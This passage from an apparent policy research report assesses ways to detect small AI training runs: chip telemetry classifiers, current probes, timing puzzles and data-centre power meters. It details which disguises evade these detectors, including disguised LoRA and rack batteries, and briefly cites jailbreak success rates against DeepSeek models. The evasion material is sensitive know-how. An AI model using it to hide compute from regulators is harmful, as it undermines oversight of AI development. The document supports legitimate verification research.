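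Ord (2025) also suggests, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pretraining compute. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens in all. If GPT-4o's answers are typical of models that do not reason at length, R1 used 12 times as many tokens, which is worth about six times as much pretraining. Six times DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 operations is 2 × 10^25, above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The conversion is crude because it averages over tasks that benefit very differently, and Ord notes that many methods stop improving beyond some length.

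Epoch AI accepts that the gains come largely with longer reasoning, but adds that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference compute. Its first objection is that the extra cost does not last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached that score with 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. Epoch very roughly estimates that such costs fall five- to tenfold each year, and names distillation as one cause. It warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

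Epoch's second objection is that the evidence for poor returns is weak. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its chart, and the slopes depend on a few data points. In another study, a revised training method improved scores more than twice as fast as GRPO, the method behind R1, though in much smaller runs than o1's. Epoch also thinks OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was still a small part of the budget.

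Its argument about costs is the more convincing of the two because it is based on measured prices for a fixed score. The returns to reinforcement learning remain uncertain because the companies that know them have not published them.

The computing needed for longer reasoning is hardly an obstacle for a small operator, even today. An answer of 8,793 tokens from a 32-billion-weight model takes 5.6 × 10^14 operations. Sixteen H100s at 5 per cent utilisation could produce more than one such answer a second, or about 120,000 a day. A monitor would see all of that computing as inference.

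### What runs under 10^23 operations have added

The published evidence is strongest for competition mathematics, where fewer than 10^20 operations more than doubled a model's score. It is next strongest for programming contests and graduate-level science questions. R1 improved at both in a run estimated at no more than 10^23 operations, and the models distilled from it kept much of that improvement with a few times 10^21 operations or fewer.

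A run of this size can also weaken a model's safeguards. When DeepSeek tested its models with prompts designed to get around their refusals, V3 gave unsafe answers 36.4 per cent of the time and R1 85.9 per cent, both without the external filter that DeepSeek recommends. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that better reasoning could make a harmful plan more workable. Exam scores do not measure that risk directly. GPQA Diamond comes closest to testing the scientific knowledge that worries regulators, and the small runs raised scores on it by between 10 and 19 points.

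The evidence that post-training improves sustained work on real software comes mainly from larger runs. R1 improved by only seven points on SWE-bench Verified, and DeepSeek explains that it did little reinforcement learning on such tasks because checking the results took too long. Cursor did much more reinforcement learning for its programming models, and its post-training of Composer 2.5 almost certainly used far more than 10^23 operations.

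Even so, such abilities may not need a large run. Cursor had to discover how to train them, whereas a later developer could try to copy them from the finished model's outputs, as s1 did with Gemini's reasoning. None of the small-budget experiments described here tried this with long programming tasks.

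## Telling training from inference at a single chip

A post-training run that adds real ability can fit on one or two servers, too few to show up in satellite images, permits or grid records. A sensor on the chip avoids this problem, because a chip goes through much the same steps whether it works alone or with ten thousand others. In 2026 two pairs of researchers tested how reliably such sensors recognise training. One pair used the telemetry that Nvidia's chips already report, and the other clamped a probe around a chip's power cable.

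### What training does to a chip

The two steps that only training has, the backward pass and the optimizer update, affect a chip in opposite ways.

*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents power recordings from 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs, with ten readings a second. In a typical fine-tuning run, the forward pass is a short stretch of high power. The backward pass involves about twice as much arithmetic, so it lasts longer, and its power varies more. LoRA shortens the backward pass.

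The optimizer update needs little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic. For every weight, the chip fetches the weight, its gradient and the optimizer's records, does about a dozen simple operations and writes the results back. The arithmetic units mostly wait for data, so the chip draws less power. *NOVAK* (2026), which proposes a new optimizer, calculates that standard software moves 1.02 gigabytes to update a network with 25.6 million weights, which is ten four-byte numbers per weight.

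At that ratio, updating a language model with 14 billion weights, stored as two-byte numbers, requires moving 280 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, the successor to the H100, moves 4.8 terabytes a second, so the update would take about 58 milliseconds. Gargiulo and Kulp measured 1.24 seconds for a cycle of two batches and one update with a model of that size on an H200. The update would therefore take only about a twentieth of the cycle, but the dip in power recurs every cycle.

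Training also fills memory, partly with the optimizer's records. In the common Adam method, these take 8 bytes per weight, according to *Gefen* (2026). Inference stores only the weights and a cache of the text so far, which grows as the answer gets longer.

Inference has two phases that load the chip differently. While a model reads a prompt (prefill), the chip processes all the tokens together and runs close to its arithmetic limit. While the model writes its answer (decode), the chip mostly waits for memory. *AIMeter* (2025) found that, with Llama 2 7B, prefill drew nearly 90 watts more at its peak than decode.

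Both phases of inference resemble parts of training. Prefill is a forward pass, and decode is limited by memory, as the optimizer update is. A single reading of a chip's utilization can therefore make inference look like training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* compared 286 configurations that involved no training, and in 101 of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training. A detector has to track how the readings change over several seconds.

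### Nine readings, once a second

Robi Rahman of MIRI and Sabiha Tajdari of the University of Virginia, who made that comparison, published their detector in June 2026. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips provide without slowing down: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data entering and leaving the chip. None of these reveals the model's weights, the training data or the code.

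Rahman and Tajdari took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop graphics card to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs as something else.

They then trained a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees, on 166 measurements from each half-minute of readings. Each tree sorts a recording through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the power rises and falls at a regular interval, and the forest combines the trees' results.

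The classifier correctly labelled 98.2 per cent of runs it had not seen before. It caught 98.9 per cent of training runs and mistook 3.06 per cent of other runs for training. These false alarms matter more when forbidden runs are rarer. The paper presents the figures as a baseline without disguises, but they cover 1,396 runs and the corpus has only 983 undisguised ones, so they must include disguised runs. The classifier had probably trained on other runs with the same disguises, which makes the test easier.

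When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight of nine chip models and tested it on the one left out, it was at least 99.4 per cent accurate on undisguised work. Its accuracy was often below 50 per cent when they trained it on one gaming or laptop card and tested it on a data-centre chip, so a regulator would need recordings from a range of chips.

To find out how the classifier handles operators who hide their training, Rahman and Tajdari played both sides for five rounds. In each round they invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. Once it had seen examples of a disguise, it caught every run that used it. The harder test was to leave one of the 20 kinds of disguise out of the training data and see whether the classifier still caught it:

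| Disguises the classifier had not seen | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| 14 kinds on a single chip | 93.8% |
| 4 kinds on several chips | 99.9% |
| Those 18 kinds together | 95.2% |
| 2 kinds by attackers who knew how the classifier worked | 87.4% and 42.6% |
| All 20 kinds | 92.2% |

The first two averages are calculated from the detection rates the paper lists for each kind. On several chips, the detection rate was at least 99.6 per cent for each of the four kinds. Chips that train together exchange data in a distinctive way, and a disguise has to hide that as well.

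These averages overstate how well the classifier would do in practice, because they give every kind of disguise equal weight, while an operator would choose whichever worked best. The classifier caught five kinds less than 90 per cent of the time, and did worst on LoRA disguised by attackers who knew how it worked. Rahman and Tajdari regard this as a disaster scenario, in which a developer has stolen the regulator's detector. Even when attackers lacked that knowledge, the hardest kind of disguise to detect escaped about 41 per cent of the time.

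They also consider training on a single chip much less important than training on several. That is reasonable for pretraining, but post-training needs far less computing. The s1 fine-tuning run, for example, took about seven chip-hours. Full fine-tuning of that model needs more memory than one chip has, but with LoRA or a smaller model, similar jobs can run on a single chip, where the classifier is weakest.

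Some disguises left evidence that none of the nine chip readings would have shown. Rahman and Tajdari used a household smart plug to measure one desktop computer's power draw at the wall socket. During normal AI work, the parts of the computer other than the graphics chip drew 68 to 80 watts. Under four kinds of disguise, they drew 180 to 230 watts because the disguise kept the main processor busy.

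### A probe on the power cable

In a September 2026 study, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 chip. The probe detects changes in the cable's magnetic field, which varies with the current. They recorded ten million samples a second for five seconds at a time.

Their 930 ordinary recordings cover 17 openly published models with between 4 and 21 billion weights. Of the recordings, 510 show training, 170 inference and 250 other computations. A random forest sorted recordings from models outside its training data into these three groups with 97 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was still 94.6 per cent when the researchers cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 38,000 samples a second, so such a fast probe was hardly necessary.

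The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. A detector that reads power once a second will usually miss a dip lasting a few dozen milliseconds, but the probe records its full shape.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made another 680 recordings of training under four disguises. The table shows how often two versions of the detector recognised the disguised training. One version was trained only on ordinary recordings. The other was also trained on three of the disguises and tested on the one left out.

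| What the chip was running | Trained on ordinary recordings only | Also trained on other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94–100% | 100% |
| Training under three of the disguises | 74–100% | 99–100% |
| Disguised LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Disguised LoRA, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The ranges show the statistical uncertainty of an average over 17 models. LoRA is hard to detect because its update is brief. In the disguised recordings, the update took up about 1 per cent of the five seconds, too little to change measurements that describe the whole recording.

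The added rule looks for the update in recordings that the detector has labelled as inference. It finds the deepest 20-millisecond dip in the current and changes the label to training if the dip is deep enough and most of the remaining signal is at low frequencies. The frequency condition excludes moments when the chip is idle, which have a different spectrum.

The resulting 98 per cent does not measure how well the rule would catch an unexpected disguise, because the researchers devised the rule after seeing how disguised LoRA escaped. They set its threshold using only ordinary recordings, choosing a value that would cause no false alarms on their recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and checked it on others, the rule added 0.6 percentage points to the false-alarm rate in one version of the detector and 2.5 in another.

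A bigger gap is that every inference recording covers only prefill. Gargiulo and Kulp ran forward passes without decoding, but a chatbot server spends much of its time decoding. Decoding, like the optimizer update, is limited by memory, and a busy server switches between prefill and decoding as requests come and go. Such a server might produce dips that the rule would mistake for updates. Without recordings of decoding, the false-alarm rate for ordinary chatbot traffic remains unknown.

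It is unclear whether the probe outperforms built-in telemetry. Gargiulo and Kulp compare their 48 to 88 per cent for disguised LoRA with the 42.6 per cent that Rahman and Tajdari report, and they attribute the improvement to the probe's speed. But the attackers in the telemetry study had examined the classifier they were trying to fool, while the probe study's four disguises were not designed to evade a particular detector. Gargiulo and Kulp also give the telemetry study's average on unseen disguises as 98.2 per cent, which is its overall accuracy. The correct average is 92.2 per cent.

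### Whether energy gives training away

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use will reveal training even if an operator disguises other signs of it. Training on a token takes three times as many operations as a forward pass over it, so they conclude that it takes three times as much energy. An operator can move that energy use around or train less, but cannot eliminate it without giving up the weight updates.

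Training uses more energy than prefill for the same number of tokens, but a power meter measures watts, not tokens. A chip that draws 600 watts for an hour uses 0.6 kilowatt-hours, whether it trains on a million tokens or runs prefill on three million. To recognise training by its energy use, a monitor would also need to know how many tokens the chip had processed.

Power is also an unreliable clue to the type of work. Wang and colleagues found that a chip's power rises with its load only until it nears a hardware limit. Beyond that point, extra work takes longer but draws hardly any more power. They found this for both fine-tuning and inference, so a busy inference server and a training run can both draw power close to the limit.

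Even the factor of three is uncertain, because it describes a forward pass over existing text. Energy per generated token depends heavily on how many requests a chip handles at once. Wang and colleagues measured a 17- to 72-fold fall as the number of simultaneous requests rose from one to 256. The amount of arithmetic also stops being a good guide to power during decoding, according to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026). At the utilisation assumed earlier for reinforcement learning, a chip spends twice as long generating a token as training on it, so at similar power, generating the token would use more energy than training on it.

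Energy use indicates how much arithmetic a given kind of run has performed. For one fine-tuning method on the H200, Wang and colleagues found that the energy used in each training step rose almost linearly with the number of operations, at about 4.5 joules per trillion. A monitor could use such a relationship, as it can use the chip's peak speed, to put an upper bound on how much training a chip could have done, but not to tell whether the chip had trained at all.

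Both detectors recognise training by its rhythm, not by total energy. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe responds only to changes in current, so it cannot measure steady power, and their classifier ignores the strength of the signal. Rahman and Tajdari propose a version of their classifier for real use in which the step that separates training from inference leaves out average power and memory levels, partly so that an operator cannot fool it by imitating another chip's levels. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the rhythm of training in the power draw of a whole facility.

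### What a disguise costs

A more defensible version of the energy argument is that a chip trains more slowly when it spends part of its time hiding the run. Gargiulo and Kulp measured this slowdown on four of their models, using ordinary full fine-tuning of the same model as the baseline. The disguises reduced the number of training tokens processed per second by 28.1 to 69.3 per cent. For disguised LoRA, the hardest to detect, the reduction was 33.8 to 69.3 per cent. It would be greater compared with ordinary LoRA, which is usually much faster than full fine-tuning.

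At worst, the run therefore takes 3.3 times as long. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that such slowdowns make hiding uneconomical at the scale of the largest models. This is persuasive for a pretraining run that already occupies a hundred thousand chips for weeks.

For fine-tuning, the cost is a weak deterrent. At the same worst-case penalty, the 74-minute job on a 70-billion-weight model would take four hours and cost $130 instead of $40. Training that model up to MIRI's post-training limit would cost about $620,000 instead of $190,000.

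Gargiulo and Kulp also mention that disguised LoRA lets the developer change the model less freely than full fine-tuning does. Results from Thinking Machines Lab suggest that this drawback, too, is small for most post-training.

### When nobody trusts the machine

Both detectors need readings that nobody has tampered with. A cloud host can rely on its own readings, because a customer who rents a chip does not control the system that reports them. An owner who controls the whole machine could send a regulator false numbers, so the readings would need protection built into the chip. Rahman is now planning a system based on hardware sensors for this reason, according to Manifund's funding page for the project, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*. A probe that measures electrical current avoids the false readings, but somebody has to install it and make sure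 that the owner does not tamper with it.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) assume that neither the computer nor the chip is trustworthy, so their method requires no report from the chip. An outside party sends the chip a puzzle and measures how long the answer takes, because a chip that is busy with something else answers late.

One of the four puzzles, a search for a number that satisfies a random condition, occupies memory and the chip's general-purpose units. Another is a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result, so extra chips cannot speed it up. A third consists of large matrix multiplications, which use the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI work.

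The fourth puzzle tests memory. The owner must keep a large block of random data in the chip's own memory, and the challenger asks at unpredictable times for a result that depends on it. If the owner has moved the block elsewhere to make room, the chip has to fetch it over a slower link. In tests with a 60-gigabyte block on an H100, moving the block to the computer's ordinary memory delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds. When a language model with 72 billion weights ran on the same chip, part of the block no longer fitted, and the delay was clearly visible.

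Answers to the first three puzzles also took longer when larger language models ran beside them. But these puzzles have to run continuously, which uses extra power, and the search and the chain of calculations noticeably slow the chip's real work. The memory test uses almost no power and barely slows the chip, but its block takes up most of the chip's memory.

Rahman and Tajdari describe this work as a study of detecting training, but the experiments ran the puzzles alongside inference only. A late answer to a puzzle shows that a chip is busy or full, which a large inference job can cause as easily as a training run. Monfared and colleagues leave the choice of thresholds to future work, so they report no detection or false-alarm rates. Their optional hardware check, based on small rounding differences between chip designs, identifies the chip's model but not the individual chip.

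The memory test may be more useful for showing that a chip is not training. A 60-gigabyte block leaves 20 gigabytes free on an H100, too little even for the LoRA run on Llama 2 7B that Raschka measured. A chip that kept passing the test at random times could still train a smaller model. The block would also keep the chip from serving a large model to customers, so the test would mainly suit chips that their owner had declared idle.

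### Training, but which kind?

Every ordinary training run that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded was a form of fine-tuning: full fine-tuning, LoRA, or full fine-tuning that adds up gradients over several batches before each update. Rahman and Tajdari's corpus includes 42 ordinary LoRA runs, fine-tuning of BERT, an older language model, and training runs on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Neither paper emphasizes this, but it means that sensors on a chip can detect the small runs that satellites and grid records miss. Five seconds of recording from one chip can be enough. But somebody has to install the sensors, and an unregistered cluster would have none.

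Both detectors show only whether a chip is training. Full fine-tuning differs from pretraining in its starting weights and training text, and neither appears in the power or telemetry readings. The same is true of training a student model in distillation, so a run that copies a forbidden ability looks the same as one that makes a chatbot more polite.

LoRA leaves a different trace from full fine-tuning, with a shorter backward pass and a much smaller update, and a detector might learn to separate the two. Gargiulo and Kulp put all three methods in one group and did not test this. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* uses power readings from a single chip to try to separate language-model training from other work, including training an image classifier. Even if this worked, it would sort runs by the type of model and not by their purpose.

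A "training" label is also weak evidence of a violation. An H100 that trains for 30 days at 35 per cent utilisation performs about 9 × 10^20 operations, less than a tenth of the amount a developer would have to declare under MIRI's draft. An inspector would have to add up the labelled time across many chips and find out whether they were working on the same model.

These detectors also depend on recordings of the right examples. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead fits its check only to recordings of the work the operator has declared, so it can flag anything that looks different without examples of training or disguises. Its main weakness is that an operator might run training during the reference recording.

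Neither paper lists a reinforcement learning run. How a detector would perform on one depends on how the developer arranges it.

DeepSeek appears to have used the same chips for generation and training in R1-Zero's 18-minute cycles. If generation took two thirds of the time, each chip would have trained for about six minutes per cycle. A classifier that works on half-minute windows would have had about 12 windows of ordinary training in each cycle, which should make such a run easy to recognise.

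Smaller reinforcement learning runs may switch between training and inference much faster, with brief updates between longer periods of generation. The disguises that were hardest to detect also made training look like inference most of the time. Those disguises slow training down, but reinforcement learning needs the generation anyway, so an honest developer's run might look like the hardest cases in these studies without losing any speed.

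When generation and training happen on different chips, as in Cursor's Composer 2 run, even a perfect detector would flag only the training chips and would correctly label the generating chips "inference".

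## Reading a data centre's workload from its power draw

A sensor on a chip can recognise training, but every chip needs its own. One power meter on a building's supply line covers all the chips inside. The total power shows roughly how much computing the site could be doing, but very little about what kind. To identify the kind, a monitor has to look at how the power changes from second to second.

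### Why a whole building swings together

In synchronous training, all the chips must exchange gradients before any can start the next step, so thousands of chips work and pause together. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes batteries for server racks, reports that an H100's power falls by 80 per cent almost instantly when it stops computing to communicate. That is 560 of its 700 watts. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 2,048 chips. If that many H100s pause together, the site's draw falls by 1.1 megawatts and rises again at the next step, often about a second later.

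When the power draw of N chips rises and falls in step, the total swing is N times that of one chip. When the chips vary independently, most of the changes cancel, and the typical fluctuation is only √N times that of one chip. For 10,000 chips, the two factors are 10,000 and 100.

Inference servers usually draw power more independently of one another than training servers do. Each one switches between reading prompts, writing answers and idling as its own requests arrive. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) finds that a facility's demand depends on how far these states coincide across machines. A server also adds and drops requests at nearly every step, so its power has no fixed period. In a chart of power by frequency (in hertz, or cycles per second), training produces a narrow peak, while inference produces a broad spread.

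Inference can also make power draw rise and fall at regular intervals. When Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests running on a server, the requests started and finished in groups, so the power pattern repeated with each group. The period was close to the time one request took. At 50 tokens a second, an answer of 128 tokens takes 2.6 seconds, which is close enough to the length of a training step that the two could be confused. Requests from human users arrive irregularly and break up this pattern, but a company processing a large batch of documents overnight might preserve it.

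### What grid operators and laboratories have recorded

Electricity companies care about these swings because they have to match supply to demand at every moment. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), the automatic controls that adjust generators work over minutes, too slowly to follow a load that changes every second. Swings at the wrong frequency could also reinforce the natural oscillations of large grids, in which distant groups of generators speed up and slow down against each other. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates that training steps of one to ten seconds fall in the same frequency range as these oscillations, 0.1 to 1 hertz.

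*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reviews what operators have measured. Dominion, the main electricity company in Virginia, found a power oscillation of about 0.40 hertz in a year of grid recordings. Its engineers first took it for a stability problem and later traced it to data centre work switching on and off. Southern Company, another American utility, now limits a connected facility's power swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz. By the arithmetic above, about 18,000 H100s working in step would produce a swing that large. Post-training runs on a few hundred chips fall far below the limit, so grid rules give utilities no reason to look for them.

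Public measurements of AI work at this level of detail are scarce, and most come from small clusters. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded the power draw of a supercomputer at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado ten times a second. One of the jobs they measured was LoRA fine-tuning of Llama 2 70B on 8, 16, 32 and 64 H100s. After a start-up of about three minutes, the power fluctuated rapidly, with occasional quieter periods, and the fluctuations became more pronounced as the number of chips grew. The standard deviation of the power rose in proportion to the number of chips, as expected if the chips work in step. However, the standard deviation covers the whole job, including the start-up and the pauses to test the model, so it is only indirect evidence that the power swings at every training step.

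Wang and colleagues recorded a second, slower rhythm in fine-tuning. Developers regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and the chips' power draw falls close to its idle level during each save. The researchers saw no such deep, regular drops in continuous inference service.

### A tracker for a wandering rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector for the step rhythm and tested it in October 2026 on simulated data centres. For training, they used a model that Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, had built from published measurements. Each run has a typical rhythm between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz. The chips compute for 55 to 80 per cent of each step, and power then drops by about 30 per cent while they synchronise. (This is much less than the 80 per cent in *EasyRider*, so the simulated training is harder to see.)

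The model also includes drift, meaning that a run's rhythm changes over time. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so the rhythm changes when chips overheat, networks become congested or faulty parts slow down. A test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency misses a rhythm that drifts.

Their tracker follows it instead, with a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves:

1. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
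2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, and divides each value by the frame's median. The logarithm of this ratio is the contrast.
3. It looks for the path through the frames, one frequency in each, that collects the most contrast. Every move to a neighbouring frequency costs one point, so the path can follow a slow drift but cannot jump between random bright spots.

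The result is a single score:

score = (total contrast along the path − number of frequency moves) ÷ number of frames

The tracker classifies a recording as training if its score exceeds a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.91 so that 1 per cent of simulated recordings without training would exceed it. One inference recording they show scored 0.73.

In the simulated site, one job takes 90 per cent of the power, four small training runs share 5 per cent, and four fine-tuning jobs share the other 5 per cent. The detector has to tell whether the large job is training or inference. It detected every run whose rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96 per cent of runs at the largest drift tested. A conventional fixed-frequency test detected 98 per cent of runs with no drift but only 23 per cent at 0.4 hertz.

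A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With an averaging time of one second, detection fell to 32 per cent, because each reading then covers about one whole training step and the highs and lows cancel out. The instruments that American grid operators use to monitor their networks report 30 or 60 times a second, according to Cheerla, so they are more than fast enough. The hourly consumption data behind an ordinary bill is too coarse to use.

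### Watching for a day, and the price of hiding

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but a day has 288 five-minute windows, so an innocent site would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. They compare each window's score with 5,000 innocent ones and call the share that scored at least as high p. They then multiply together the values of

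1 ÷ (2√p)

for all windows so far, and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window in the top 1 per cent multiplies the product by 5, and a middling one by 0.7. In 2,000 simulated innocent days, this test raised three false alarms.

The tracker was also tested against eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and in 43 of them it still detected at least 95 per cent of five-minute windows. The two most effective disguises are variants of one approach, which disturbs the rhythm without slowing the chips, but the model learns less from the same amount of computing.

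| Disguise | Windows that escaped | Runs caught within an hour | Runs caught within a day | Extra computing for the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most effective variant | 73% | 44% | 87% | 93% |
| Other variant | 55% | 68% | 100% | 267% |

The more effective variant also has the lower overhead, which fell to 81 per cent when the researchers retuned the training for it. They measured these overheads on a model with 30 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the models that rules would target, so the figures may not apply to those larger models.

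As with the disguises for a single chip, the penalty does little to deter small runs. It would add about $13 to the $14 fine-tuning run that produced s1.

The day-long test also suits pretraining better than short runs. When no training run is under way, the test's running product of scores shrinks by an average of about 18 per cent per window. After a day without training, it would be around 10^-24, and a new run would need at least 90 minutes of the highest possible scores to raise an alarm. The s1 run lasted only 26 minutes. A monitor could restart the calculation every hour, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Kimpson and colleagues tested only runs that began when the monitoring did and lasted the whole day.

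### False matches and flattened signals

All of these detection rates come from simulated power. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference model themselves and have not checked it against recordings, though they plan to record real clusters. They deliberately made the model noisy, which should make their task harder, but they acknowledge that the false-alarm rate holds only if real sites resemble the simulated ones. The problem may affect the whole field, since Cheerla's review found no data centre model that researchers had successfully tested, without further adjustment, against a new measured grid disturbance.

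A second weakness would remain even with perfect data, because the meter detects a regular schedule and work other than training can have one. The researchers simulated five loads that train nothing, including a scientific program with a repeating cycle, inference requests that arrive in regular bursts, and a chip's power controller. Three classifiers, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent on ordinary inference, labelled at least 97 per cent of these recordings as training. On a real A100, the power controller produced its own rhythm at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz whenever the load varied.

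A site's owner could reduce such false alarms by first letting inspectors record the site's normal work, as *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* does for one chip. Some false alarms will remain, because a program that performs the same operations as training but discards the result draws identical power, and no analysis of the recording can distinguish the two.

Batteries are a more practical obstacle. A large enough battery between the chips and the meter charges during pauses in computing and discharges during the computing, so the meter shows a steady power draw. Operators have a legitimate reason to install one, because it protects the grid. With *EasyRider*'s design, an 80 per cent drop in a rack's power reaches the grid as a gradual change over tens of seconds. Limits like Southern Company's will encourage operators to install such equipment, which makes a meter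 at the site boundary less informative about the workload.

Kimpson and colleagues suggest moving the meter to the chips' side of the energy store, or putting one on the store itself, since it has to charge and discharge at the rhythm of training. But *EasyRider* puts its batteries inside the racks, so inspectors would need a meter in or near every rack and would lose much of the convenience of measuring a whole building at once.

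### Fine-tuning at a large site and at a small one

The simulated site always contains four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, even when there is nothing to detect, so the tracker's threshold allows for them. Each accounts for 1.25 per cent of the site's peak power. At a site with 16,384 chips, as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 200 chips, whereas the largest fine-tuning job for Olmo Hybrid used 64. Almost every post-training run in a published paper would be part of the background that the tracker is designed to ignore.

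The study provides little evidence about runs between this size and the dominant one. In one test, the researchers reduced the main run's share of the power to as little as 20 per cent, and the tracker still detected every run. But they gave the freed power to the other training and fine-tuning jobs, not to inference, and the tracker may have responded to those jobs. The test doesn't cover the more likely case of a company that fine-tunes a model on a fifth of its chips and serves customers with the rest.

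A fine-tuning job should be much easier to detect when it has a small site to itself. In Ko and Zhu's model, fine-tuning has a slower rhythm than large training runs, between 0.3 and 0.7 hertz, and its power falls by 80 per cent in each pause. Those frequencies are within the tracker's search range, and the deeper swing should help. Kimpson and colleagues show a clear peak in a simulated fine-tuning recording, but they give no detection rate for a site where fine-tuning is the main load.

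Some real jobs will probably be harder to detect than this model implies. It describes only the early part of fine-tuning, and Ko and Zhu report that power later stays high and nearly constant. The pauses are also shorter when the chips exchange less data, and LoRA runs exchange very little. A link of 50 gigabytes a second would carry even the 2.8 gigabytes of gradients from a rank-256 run on Llama 3.1 8B in about 0.06 seconds, and a meter that averages over half a second would blur such a dip. A job on one chip has no exchange, and Kimpson and colleagues found that the steps changed an A100's power by only 0.4 per cent. The fluctuations that Vercellino and colleagues recorded were easier to see partly because their software kept moving data between the chips and the computers' main memory.

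Power metering also works only at sites that someone has already found. Sixty-four H100s draw about 82 kilowatts. Koopmanschap and Barten find that, at around 100 kilowatts, the size of the load does not distinguish a data centre from outside, and they cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above that size. A fast meter on the right supply line might well reveal the regular power pattern of training, but utilities would have to install thousands of these meters to find one hidden site.

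At a registered site, the tracker would also detect permitted fine-tuning, so an inspector would want to know how large the run is. Total energy is a poor guide, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on A100s to calculate how much hidden work a power meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was more than the machine's entire declared capacity, and with the strictest extra checks it was still 5.9 per cent of that capacity. For 10,000 H100s over a month, 5.9 per cent would be 1.5 × 10^24 operations, 15 times MIRI's limit on post-training.

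### Reinforcement learning

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Vercellino and colleagues recorded a reinforcement learning run, and Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate one. The published details of R1-Zero, which made 16 weight updates in each 18-minute cycle, allow a rough prediction. If training took a third of the cycle, each update lasted about 22 seconds. If the chips trained at 30 per cent utilisation on answers of 4,000 tokens, an update took only about 3 seconds. The tracker covers rhythms with a period between 0.6 and 3.3 seconds:

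| Rhythm | Time per cycle | Inside the tracker's range? |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs, Ko and Zhu's model | 0.7 to 2 seconds | yes |
| Fine-tuning, Ko and Zhu's model | 1.4 to 3.3 seconds | yes |
| Data centre rhythm recorded by Dominion | 2.5 seconds | yes |
| Large jobs on Nvidia's H100 servers, measured | 1 second to tens of seconds | partly |
| R1-Zero, each update (calculated) | 3 to 22 seconds | mostly not |
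| R1-Zero, whole cycle | 18 minutes | no |

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* cites measurements of large jobs that show some ordinary training, not only reinforcement learning, is too slow for the tracker. Kimpson and colleagues note that a monitor can search for slower rhythms by using longer frames, though it then has fewer frames to follow in each recording.

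The 18-minute cycle might be a better sign of a run like R1-Zero. Power would probably be moderate while the chips wrote answers, fall while they waited for the longest ones, and rise during training, repeating for more than a week. Even a meter that reads once a minute could record this pattern. The tracker cannot use it, because it analyses each 16-second frame separately. The pattern would also not be proof, since a company running scheduled batches of inference could produce a similar one.

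If separate chips do the generating and the training, whether a power meter can pick out the training depends on where the meter is. The hypothetical reinforcement learning run as large as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining has 1,800 chips training and 3,600 generating, or 225 training servers and 450 generating servers with eight chips each. Suppose they are all in one building. If the training servers cut their power by 30 per cent together, the building's total falls by the peak draw of about 68 servers. If each generating server fluctuates independently by 40 per cent, as in Kimpson and colleagues' inference model, the combined fluctuation is √450 × 0.4, or about 8 servers' worth. The training would stand out clearly, provided that its steps were fast enough for the tracker.

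That advantage shrinks if the generating servers work in step, for example because they all start new answers after each update. It disappears if the developer puts those servers elsewhere, as Cursor did for Composer 2.

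## Network traffic, and training spread over many small sites

If a developer splits a reinforcement learning run between buildings, any one power meter measures only part of it, but the buildings still have to exchange data. The amount, frequency and direction of this traffic depend on the kind of work, so a monitor on the network links between machines could detect training that a power meter misses.

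### What each activity sends

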